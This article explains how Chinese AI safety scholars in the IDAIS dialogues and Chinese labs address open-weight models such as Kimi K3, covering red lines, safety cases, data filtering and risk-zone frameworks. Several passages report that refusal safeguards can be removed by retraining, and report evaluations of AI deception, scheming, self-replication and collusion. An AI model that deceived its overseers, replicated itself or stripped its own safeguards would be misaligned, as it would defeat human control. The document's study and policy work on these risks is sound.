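# Chinese AI safety scholars, US–China Track II dialogues and open-weight AI

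## What are these dialogues, and who takes part from China?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of unofficial meetings where senior scientists and policy scholars from China, the West and a few other countries discuss the most serious risks of artificial intelligence and sign joint statements. The first took place in England in October 2023, and the fifth in London in April 2026. Over the same years, Chinese companies became the leading publishers of open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify. In the joint statements, the signatories call for tight control over the most capable AI systems, but a company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over that model. The scholars have seldom addressed this tension directly.

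### Open weights, and the case of Kimi K3

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the files of their best models on their own servers and sell access to them, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the file.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can take down its own download page but cannot patch or withdraw the copies on other people's machines. If it only hosted the model, it could do either overnight. For this reason, the London statement, printed in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls such releases "irreversible".

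Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and staff who watch for misuse, work only when the developer hosts the model, so they don't protect downloaded copies. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals with a little more training.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. The Beijing Municipal Government, in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), said the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any other open model, and performs close to the level of the leading closed ones. On 27 July Moonshot posted the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Willison, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), gave the file size as 1.56 terabytes. That is too large for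 an ordinary laptop, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could rent the hardware to run it.

Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, described Kimi K3's licence as a modified MIT licence, a permissive one that lets users download, alter and retrain the model. Willison quotes the one condition Moonshot added to the standard text for the earlier Kimi K2: products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2". This condition concerned only branding and gave Moonshot no way to know who was running a copy, or for what purpose.

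Headlines about K3 call it "open source", and Chinese speakers generally use the equivalent term, 开源. The term is broader than open weights, since it also covers open code, data and tools. Moonshot published K3's weights along with a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure. A Chinese official or scholar who praises open source may therefore favour sharing code and still have doubts about publishing the weights of the most capable models.

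### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. Track II means unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and company staff, who cannot bind their governments. Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, coined the two terms in 1981.

The United States and China now have both kinds of dialogue on AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that by September they were considering a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Professors could sketch such a system but not run it, because it needs someone with authority on each side.

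Unofficial talks can work out ideas before governments are ready to endorse them. IDAIS supporters' favorite precedent is Pugwash, the series of East–West scientists' conferences on nuclear weapons that began in 1957. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits Pugwash with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which helped to host one of the AI dialogues, so the comparison comes from a sympathetic source. It also shows the limits of unofficial talks, since the first of those treaties came six years after the first conference, and governments had to negotiate and sign all three.

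The evidence that IDAIS itself has had influence is weaker. Zhang Ya-Qin, one of its four founders, has called its statements "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's. The remark appears in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an announcement by FAR.AI, the research non-profit that then housed the organisers. Zhang is well placed to know, but he is also an interested party, and he did not name a law or policy document that drew on the statements.

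Unofficial channels can continue when official interest fades. Saad Siddiqui, a researcher with the organisers, told Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) that enthusiasm for governments' AI safety summits had waned, and argued that research institutions and national laboratories should work together directly instead.

IDAIS is an international dialogue rather than a strictly US–China one. Two of its best-known members, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, work in Canada. Signatories of its statements include Britons, an OECD official, a former president of Ireland and an executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator. There are also narrower US–China meetings. On 30 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public meeting on Capitol Hill at which American and Chinese scholars jointly warned of existential risks from AI, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's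 *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spoke at the meeting, where nobody was negotiating for either government.

### The five meetings

Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, convened the first dialogue with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang. More than twenty scientists and governance experts met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023. Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute, gives those dates and adds that only some participants signed the statement. The partners were FAR.AI, the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). They waited to publish the statement until 31 October, the day before the British government's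 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Gardels places the dialogue at Bletchley, but CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the correct location and lists nineteen signatories.

After Ditchley, the series gained a permanent organiser, the Safe AI Forum, a US non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk that began as a project of FAR.AI. The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the IDAIS website. The series also gained Chinese hosts. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, co-hosted the second meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024, at a hotel by the Summer Palace. On the first day, the scientists discussed technical and regulatory questions and agreed on a list of red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that an AI system must never have or show. On the second day, they took the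 list to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), another FAR.AI announcement. FAR.AI did not identify the officials, and enthusiasm expressed in a meeting is weak evidence that they would act on the list.

The Venice meeting, held in early September 2024 at the Berggruen Institute's Casa dei Tre Oci, followed much the same plan with a different audience. The scientists first drafted a statement on AI safety as a "global public good", then presented it to a group of policymakers and other experts that included Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. The organisers mention no Chinese official in that group.

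The fourth dialogue, on deception by AI systems, returned the series to China and took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The Safe AI Forum ran it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Afterwards the scientists again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives, whom the IDAIS website again does not name. Both dialogues held in China therefore gave the scientists a meeting with officials. Those two meetings are the most concrete evidence on record on whether the dialogues reach policymakers in Beijing, though the officials' replies are not public.

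The fifth dialogue, planned for early 2026, took place from 17 to 19 April at the Royal Society in London, co-hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The participants issued a statement, which Tsinghua calls the London Declaration, on cyberattacks and biological misuse. It explicitly addresses open-weight models. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that all four founders signed. It reports no session with officials in London. It also says that Heide had led a delegation to Tsinghua the month before to discuss AI safety with Yao and others, which suggests that some of the work goes on between the dialogues.

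### The Chinese participants

Four participants from China appear repeatedly in these dialogues. Andrew Yao (姚期智) is the most eminent scientist of the group. Born in Shanghai, he made his career at American universities, including Princeton, and took Chinese citizenship in 2015. At Tsinghua he is dean of both the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI. Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) comes from industry. He is a former president of the search company Baidu and the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

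The other two work on policy and diplomacy. Xue Lan (薛澜) is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). In April 2026, the University of Hong Kong (HKU) also listed him as dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's international graduate school. Fu Ying (傅莹) is a retired diplomat who served as a vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain. The IDAIS lists include her name without a post. She is the closest to a foreign-policy insider among the Chinese participants, and Track II dialogues are meant to include former officials of her rank.

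Writers often confuse attending a dialogue with signing its statement. The table is based on the published lists and counts as "from China" everyone with a post at a Chinese institution, plus Fu.

| Meeting | Signatories (from China) | Yao | Zhang | Xue | Fu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 (4) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 (13) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
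| Venice, September 2024 | 31 (11) | yes | records conflict | yes | yes |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 (15) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| London, April 2026 | at least 4 (2) | yes | yes | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |

The sources on Venice conflict only about Zhang. He certainly attended. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) lists him among the participants, and FAR.AI lists him among the conveners. His name is missing from the signatories under the Venice statement in a mirror copy of the IDAIS website, but his profile on the IDAIS organisers' own page labels him "IDAIS-Venice Signatory". One of the two is a clerical error. An omission from the list seems likelier than a refusal to sign, since he signed statements before and after Venice and praised the meeting's results in the organisers' press release. It is safest to say that Zhang co-convened the Venice meeting.

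The same gap is clearer in Shanghai. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended as the head of a host institution, though he is not on the IDAIS list of signatories. The list does include two of the laboratory's research scientists, Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie, but their signatures do not mean that the laboratory endorsed the statement.

That laboratory, usually called Shanghai AI Lab, is a government-backed research institute that both builds and tests models. It does much of its risk work with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise devoted to AI safety, whose founder and chief executive, Brian Tse (谢旻希), signed in Shanghai. A third body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of existing institutions rather than a new agency. It dates from February 2025 and presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain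 and other countries.

Two employees of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, also signed in Shanghai. Their signatures could bring the text to the attention of people who draft technical standards, though they did not commit the ministry to anything.

The dialogues are weakest in company participation. Zhipu AI, which publishes open-weight models, had its chief executive on the Beijing list and its chief scientist on the Venice one. ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and a co-founder of the model developer StepFun signed in Shanghai. At the first four meetings, nobody listed a post at Moonshot AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, three of the best-known Chinese publishers of open weights. These companies decide whether a model like Kimi K3 goes online for anyone to download. Some of their executives may have attended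 the sessions in Beijing or Shanghai, where the organisers named hardly anyone, but their signatures are missing.

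## What have the scholars asked for on releasing model weights?

The IDAIS signatories have not called for a ban on open-weight models. They made their most specific requests in London in April 2026, when they asked developers to test models with dangerous cyber capabilities before release and to delay publication where necessary. They also asked developers of open-weight models to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. The signatories did not mention open weights in Beijing and Venice two years earlier, but several of their requests there become difficult or impossible to meet once a company has published a model's weights.

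### Beijing: red lines and registration

In March 2024 the signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five limits, and described the list as incomplete:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers building new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
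- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines.

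The limits apply to every AI system, with no exemption or special rule for open-weight models, but the wording is harder for those models to meet. For example, the limits on cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, regardless of what it does in normal use. A company that hosts a model might argue that its filters and refusals keep a dangerous ability out of reach, but a company that publishes the weights cannot rely on that argument.

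To enforce the limits, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They said registration should give each government a view of the most advanced AI within its borders and "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The word "distribution" is the closest the Beijing signatories came to mentioning open weights. A government that knows about a model in advance can stop a company from posting it, but has no control over copies people abroad have already made.

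The signatories also proposed making access to global markets conditional on a country's regulations passing an international audit. That would put more pressure on a company that sells a service abroad than on one that gives its weights away, since foreign users can download the weights without buying anything.

The signatories said developers should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines, and suggested rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs as ways to do so. They also wanted to prevent the spread of the most dangerous technologies "while ensuring broad access to the benefits of AI". They did not explain whether broad access means access to the weights themselves or only to services that run on them, and much of the later disagreement is about this question.

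### Venice and Shanghai: proof before release, monitoring after it

Six months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) set out how a developer might meet that burden. The scientists proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but a developer would have to submit a safety case before deploying a model above them. The signatories defined a safety case as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the system's design is safe, and noted that other safety-critical branches of engineering already use such cases.

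Governments would require independent auditors to examine the model before deployment, with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. For models above the thresholds, governments could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it.

The signatories considered checks before deployment insufficient because AI systems may behave unpredictably when they interact with users and with each other. They asked for monitoring after release, which could include continuous automated assessment of the model's behaviour and a central database of incidents. They also suggested checks that run alongside the model and shut it down safely if someone operates it outside the conditions assumed in its safety case. Finally, they wanted research on how governments could verify developers' claims and, in time, each other's. Possible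 methods ranged from audits to mechanisms built into AI chips.

The July 2025 Shanghai statement concerned deception, particularly evidence that some AI systems already undermine their creators' attempts to control them. According to IDAIS's summary, the statement asks developers to provide safety assurance, including monitoring before and after deployment. It asks the international community to set verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards, and it asks researchers to work on systems that are safe by design, instead of adding safety at the end. The summary does not mention open weights. Of these requests, safe design would still help published models most, because a protection built into a model is copied along with its weights, but the protection would have to still work after users retrain the model.

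### An open-weight release under the Venice requirements

The Venice signatories did not explain how their requirements apply to open weights, so the test below is an inference from their text. Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a model above the early-warning thresholds.

Registering a model is straightforward, because the company can tell the authorities about it before training or publishing it. But the register will soon be out of date, because other people will modify the model and publish their own versions, which the original developer may not know about.

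An open-weight company can also write a safety case, but it has to argue differently from a competitor that hosts its model. The competitor can concede that its model knows how to help with a pathogen, and then argue that refusals, filters and account bans will stop a malicious user. The open-weight company has to assume that the user has removed every safeguard, so it must show that the model could not give serious help even then, or that defences elsewhere in society would prevent the harm. It should also allow for improvements that users make later, such as giving the model new tools or training it on specialist data. This case becomes harder to make as models become more capable.

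Auditors can examine a model before its weights are published as thoroughly as they would a closed one. Their decision matters more, though, because they can't reverse an approval after publication, whereas they could later have a hosted model taken offline.

Monitoring mostly fails because the developer cannot see what people type into downloaded copies. Some of the Venice proposals would still work. Victims and security researchers can report incidents to a central database, and a hospital or power company can disclose that it relies on the model. Cloud companies that host the model for paying customers could also watch for misuse. The people most determined to cause harm would avoid all of these measures by renting or buying their own hardware.

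Automatic shutdown does not work on downloaded copies, because whoever runs a copy can delete any check the developer ships with it.

Open weights make verification between governments easier in one respect. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out how outsiders can check an AI system "without exposing model weights or trade secrets". Much of that problem goes away with an open-weight model, because an American institute can download a Chinese model and repeat the developer's tests without asking permission. The institute still cannot tell from the published weights whether the company has a stronger, unpublished model.

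The Venice requirements therefore do not rule out open weights, but meeting them would depend almost entirely on the decision to publish. A government that followed them would need a stricter standard for open models than for hosted ones, or at least a later release date.

### London: delay, and filter the training data

The signatories in London drew part of this conclusion. In the full text, which Tsinghua AIR published in English and Chinese, they treated cyberattacks as the more urgent danger. They expected non-state groups with very limited resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

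The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before deployment and a delayed release. They wanted a "legal compact" to set the thresholds, rather than rely on voluntary promises alone. The delays, which need not be permanent, would give people time to assess the risk and fix weaknesses. The signatories considered this particularly important for open-weight releases.

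The signatories also wanted robust access controls, such as identity checks, for models with the most advanced cyberattack capabilities. A developer cannot check the identity of everyone who copies published weights, so this request, taken literally, would keep the weights of such models private for as long as the controls are needed. The signatories did not say so explicitly.

The signatories advised developers of closed models to reduce biological risks by strengthening refusals, verifying users' identities and monitoring use. They advised developers of open-weight models to filter the most dangerous biological material out of the data before training, so that the model never learns it. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in the model and teaches the model not to share it. The signatories called filtering "one of the few potential mitigations for open-weight releases", but expected it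 only to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities while researchers look for something stronger.

One weakness is that a user who has the missing data can train the model on it afterwards. The signatories therefore asked governments to help secure the most worrying datasets on pathogens. They also recommended that only vetted users have access to high-consequence biological capabilities until society has better defences. A company following that advice could not publish a model with those capabilities. This is the strictest request the scholars have jointly made on open weights, and it applies to any model with those capabilities, whatever its size or country of origin.

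### The Peking University workshop

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight AI, credits these models with enabling breakthrough research and broadening access to powerful tools. It also acknowledges the risks and finds that safety practices differ widely between developers and between countries. Open weights help outside researchers find problems because they can look inside the model and test it as they like, whereas they can study a closed model only as far as its owner allows.

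An earlier workshop in Beijing on the safety of open-source AI started from these benefits. The Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University hosted it on 10 and 11 December 2024. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, ran the discussion and drew up a statement with the participants. In *Statement on Enhancing International Collaboration on Open-Source AI Safety*, Castro, the center's director, argued that countries need not compete on the foundations of safety, and that open models are a good subject for cooperation because they are already public.

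Xu and Castro had already reported in *How Experts in China and the United Kingdom View AI Risks* (August 2024) that the experts they interviewed in the two countries largely agreed on the benefits and risks of open-source AI.

The workshop statement, which the Center for Data Innovation published, deals mainly with research and cooperation. The participants asked governments to:

- name the safety of open-source AI as a critical area for international collaboration;
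- avoid restricting research on the safety and governance of open-source models;
- support consistent reporting of incidents across countries.

They also wanted tests that even "countries with strained relationships" could trust. Their request about restrictions protects research on open models, but it does not extend to letting companies publish any model they like.

The participants recommended that researchers concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the extra danger that comes from making a model widely available. This standard requires asking how much a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and other models, not just whether it can explain something harmful. The approach guards against blaming open models for dangers that exist anyway. Its weakness is that when many companies release models in turn, each release may add little risk to the one before while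 the total keeps rising.

The main difference from IDAIS is that the Beijing and Venice signatories wanted developers to show that a powerful model was safe before deploying it, while the workshop participants asked researchers to measure and reduce the added risk. The participants proposed no registration, safety case or delay. Their approach suits models that are already public, but it gives a government no way to stop a release that it has reason to fear.

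The workshop statement also can't be attributed to any particular Chinese scholar. The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which keeps their names secret, and according to the statement, some of them may disagree with parts or all of it. Yang Yaodong, who works at the host institute, had signed both the Beijing and Venice statements, but the rule conceals whether he took part in the workshop. The IDAIS texts are better evidence of what named people were willing to support publicly.

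### Yao, Zhang and Xue in their own words

Yao, Zhang and Xue co-authored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, May 2024). The paper warned of large-scale social harms, malicious use and an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous systems. The three therefore shared a concern about extreme risks before DeepSeek and Moonshot made Chinese open-weight models famous. In their individual remarks since then, they have said much more about international cooperation than about publishing weights.

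Yao's main worry is that nobody can guarantee how advanced AI will behave. *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports that he told a journalist at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that artificial general intelligence, unlike traditional algorithms, comes without theoretical guarantees. He did not discuss open weights there. On 18 July 2026, he opened a closed-door session at the same conference. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that AI safety cannot come from isolation and needs open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations. Yao was talking about how scientists test AI, and they can share a test without publishing the model, so his remarks are not an argument for open-weight models.

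Zhang's recorded remarks are even more general. The International Telecommunication Union's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that he called for continued investment in research to define red lines. The ITU is a United Nations agency. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) reports that he joined the other scientists at Venice in September 2024 in urging governments and researchers to act together against catastrophic risks. Neither remark is specific to open weights. The strongest evidence of Zhang's and Yao's views on that subject is their signatures in London, which commit them to the case for delaying some releases.

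Xue's position is the hardest of the three to determine, though his opinion perhaps matters most to the government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls him an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. At Senator Sanders's meeting in April 2026, Xue proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could work together. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) lists safety technologies, mutual recognition of standards, interoperability protocols and shared systems for monitoring risk as areas for this work, but does not list rules on releasing weights.

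At the end of July 2026, Xue gave an interview to *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which Pekingnology (2026) translated. He named loss of control as the most concerning risk and insisted that humans must keep ultimate control of AI systems. He said that a cycle in which AI improves itself without human engineers was a stage "that must be avoided". He also spoke warmly about helping poorer countries to use AI, since few of them can afford to develop large models. He talked about Chinese companies going abroad to deploy systems and build infrastructure, but did not mention open weights, which would be another way to help.

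That same month, he spoke at a Concordia AI forum in Shanghai. Concordia listed him as one of five speakers "on open weights, recursive self-improvement, and global AI governance". The listing does not specify which of these subjects he discussed, so it does not establish whether he favours limits on open release.

Public silence on open weights is weak evidence of a scholar's views. As Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains, prominent Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines, although they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a policy. A scholar who says nothing may be cautious, undecided or interested in something else.

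Signatories also disagree about the remedy. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, signed the Beijing statement and an earlier open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models. Logogram reports that he later preferred speeding up work on defences to slowing down work on capabilities. Huang argued that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. He was not discussing open weights, but defenders of open release can use the same reasoning.

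Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University goes further towards openness than any of the other scholars. In *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径*, written after the July conference, Jiang (2026) argued that AI should be a public resource for common development and that a few countries should not monopolise it. He recommended opening source code and sharing technology more widely to release AI's potential for innovation. He also acknowledged risks to data and network security, and wanted countries to give development and security equal attention. He wrote about source code, so the article does not commit him to publishing the weights of every frontier model.

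His idea of a public resource differs from the one the scientists endorsed in Venice, where they described AI *safety* as a global public good. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), discussed whether open models themselves are global public goods. Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can be shut out. Published weights come close to meeting both conditions for anyone who has the hardware. They appeal to a university in a poor country because nobody can be shut out, which is also why the London signatories wanted some releases to wait.

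## How do Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI assess the risk of open models?

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI sort models into green, yellow and red zones by how close each comes to causing catastrophic harm. They published their method, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2025 and revised it in July 2026. Many of the framework's safety measures work only if the developer keeps control of the model, so in November 2026 Concordia and the model developer Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, added a companion framework for open weights. The companion framework treats a downloadable model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab found that no model had crossed a red line, but in August 2026 Concordia reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on its own monitoring platform.

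### From a list of risks to a zone

The framework is voluntary. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it as an example for developers of general-purpose models to adopt. A developer that follows it first lists the ways its model could cause severe harm, including misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks such as fraud by several AI agents working together.

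The developer then sets red lines, and yellow lines before them at which it should start taking more precautions. One red line in biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". To see how close a model is to this line, a developer can use existing sets of test questions, such as WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills.

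An early version of the yellow line appears in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper on balancing safety and capability that guides the laboratory's work. That version closely resembles the early-warning thresholds the IDAIS signatories proposed in Venice three months earlier.

Next, the developer works out how the model could contribute to crossing a red line. It looks at three things, which the framework abbreviates to E-T-C:

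- The deployment environment (E) is where people use the model, and under what controls.
- The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, from a criminal to a flaw in the model itself.
- The enabling capability (C) is the skill that makes the harm possible.

For example, a model that can write working attack code has an enabling capability for cybercrime, but the danger also depends on who can access the model and whether anyone monitors its use.

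This analysis places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer can release a green model as usual and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red model, the developer must stop development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. After adding safeguards, the developer assesses the model again. In the 2026 version, internal risk committees and review boards oversee the process.

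### The same model, hosted and downloadable

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the main framework's yellow-zone measures depend on checking users' identities, filtering the hosted model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy it. The developer loses all three when it publishes the weights. They also note that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

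Their companion framework keeps the existing red and yellow lines but changes how developers measure a model against them. It also adds a fourth consideration, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm.

As an illustration, suppose a model can explain why a biology experiment failed. Shanghai AI Lab tests for this skill because it could help someone who is trying to make a weapon. The assessment changes as follows when the company publishes the weights:

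| | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | The company's servers, with filters and usage logs | Any sufficiently powerful computer, in any country |
| Threat source | Account holders, whom the company can ban | Anyone who can run the file or find someone else to run it |
| Enabling capability | What the model will do with its refusals and filters in place | The most a skilled team can get out of it after retraining |
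| Societal resilience | Defences such as screening of DNA orders | The same defences, plus any tools defenders build with the weights |

A model could be green when hosted but yellow or red when downloadable, even though its parameters are identical. Most ordinary users could not strip the safeguards from a very large model themselves, but Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can do it and post the altered copy for everyone else.

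Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI want developers to attack their own models before release by retraining them for harmful purposes, editing their weights and then measuring what the altered models can do. Testing a model only with prompts gives a lower bound on how dangerous it could be. Safeguards inside a model are often fragile. In one line of research the two organizations cite, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge.

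The developer then estimates the model's marginal risk, a measure also favoured at the Peking University workshop. A model that outperforms the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well behind them needs only simplified tests. Because risk can build up over many releases, Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the thresholds periodically.

The companion also changes what each zone means. A developer may publish a green model's weights in full, but the risk must be acceptable even from uncensored or maliciously retrained copies. For a yellow model, the developer can release the weights in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or run the model as an online service while considering publication. A red model stays unpublished. If a model turns out to be red after publication, limiting the damage depends on other people's defences.

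Like the London signatories, Tse and colleagues favour filtering the training data, which they rank among the most durable protections. But they note that a user can still supply the filtered-out information in a prompt, and that researchers do not yet know exactly which training texts produce which abilities.

The companion contains no numerical thresholds for these judgements. Developers are supposed to weigh all four considerations together, so a company eager to publish could easily decide that society is resilient enough. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but this is also hard to assess because published weights reach every country at once, including those that do not screen DNA orders.

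The companion also leaves loss of control out of its list of risks that open release makes worse, which is debatable. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk, and say they will add it if such evidence appears. They may be right that publishing a model makes it no more likely to misbehave, but a company could not shut down thousands of copies the way it could shut down a hosted model that escaped control. The companion keeps the main framework's red lines on loss of control, so a model that crosses one would still be too dangerous to publish.

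### What the laboratory's tests found

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the first version of the framework to 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Thirteen had published weights, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. The laboratory labels these "open-source". The other five were closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

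For cyberattacks, the researchers used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice server and find a hidden piece of text. They also tested whether a model could analyse a vulnerability and write a working attack by itself. In biology and chemistry, they tested models' hazardous knowledge and ability to correct laboratory procedures. For persuasion, they measured how far a conversation with the model shifted the opinions expressed by people or other models.

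| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
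| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given |

The laboratory did not assign collusion to a risk zone because the risk depends on how many systems interact, so a single model's capability is not enough to determine it. It also warned that newer models were getting gradually lower safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

The persuasion result shows that the original zones don't suit open weights well. Most of the 18 models were in the yellow zone and only five were closed, so at least five of the yellow models had published weights. The framework required controlled deployment for yellow models, which was no longer possible for these.

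The biological result is harder to interpret. Shanghai AI Lab said it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment before it could say more. Its tests of hazardous knowledge also measured how often a model refused to answer, which is weak evidence of how dangerous a downloadable model is.

Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the tests in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, dated 15 February 2026. They assessed 13 newer models, seven of them with published weights, in five areas: cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. They gave the spread of open models as one reason for the update. By late 2025, open models accounted for about a third of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models.

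Liu and colleagues made the cyber tests considerably harder and expanded PACEbench, a set of simulated attack environments, from 15 to 32 scenarios. In the capture-the-flag exercises, models quickly solved tasks of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They often succeeded on the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own errors. The researchers also developed a defensive method in which one AI attacks a system and another repairs it, over repeated rounds.

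In the persuasion tests, newer reasoning models were much more effective than earlier generations. A training method intended to make models harder to manipulate reduced the shift in their opinions by up to 62.36% without harming their general abilities.

In the deception tests, models became less honest even on unrelated subjects when flawed examples made up just 1–5% of the training data. A user who retrains an open model could therefore make it less trustworthy by accident. Other additions covered agents that alter their own memory and tools, and self-replication under harder conditions.

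Version 1.5 had no new tests for biology or chemistry. The omission is significant because the laboratory had been unable to rule out the yellow zone in those areas in 2025, and the IDAIS signatories later made their strictest request of open-weight developers on biological risk. The results also date quickly. Moonshot's model in this round was a one-trillion-parameter version of Kimi K2, and the much larger Kimi K3 followed less than six months after testing ended. Neither round included a model from Shanghai AI Lab.

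### Concordia's monitoring platform

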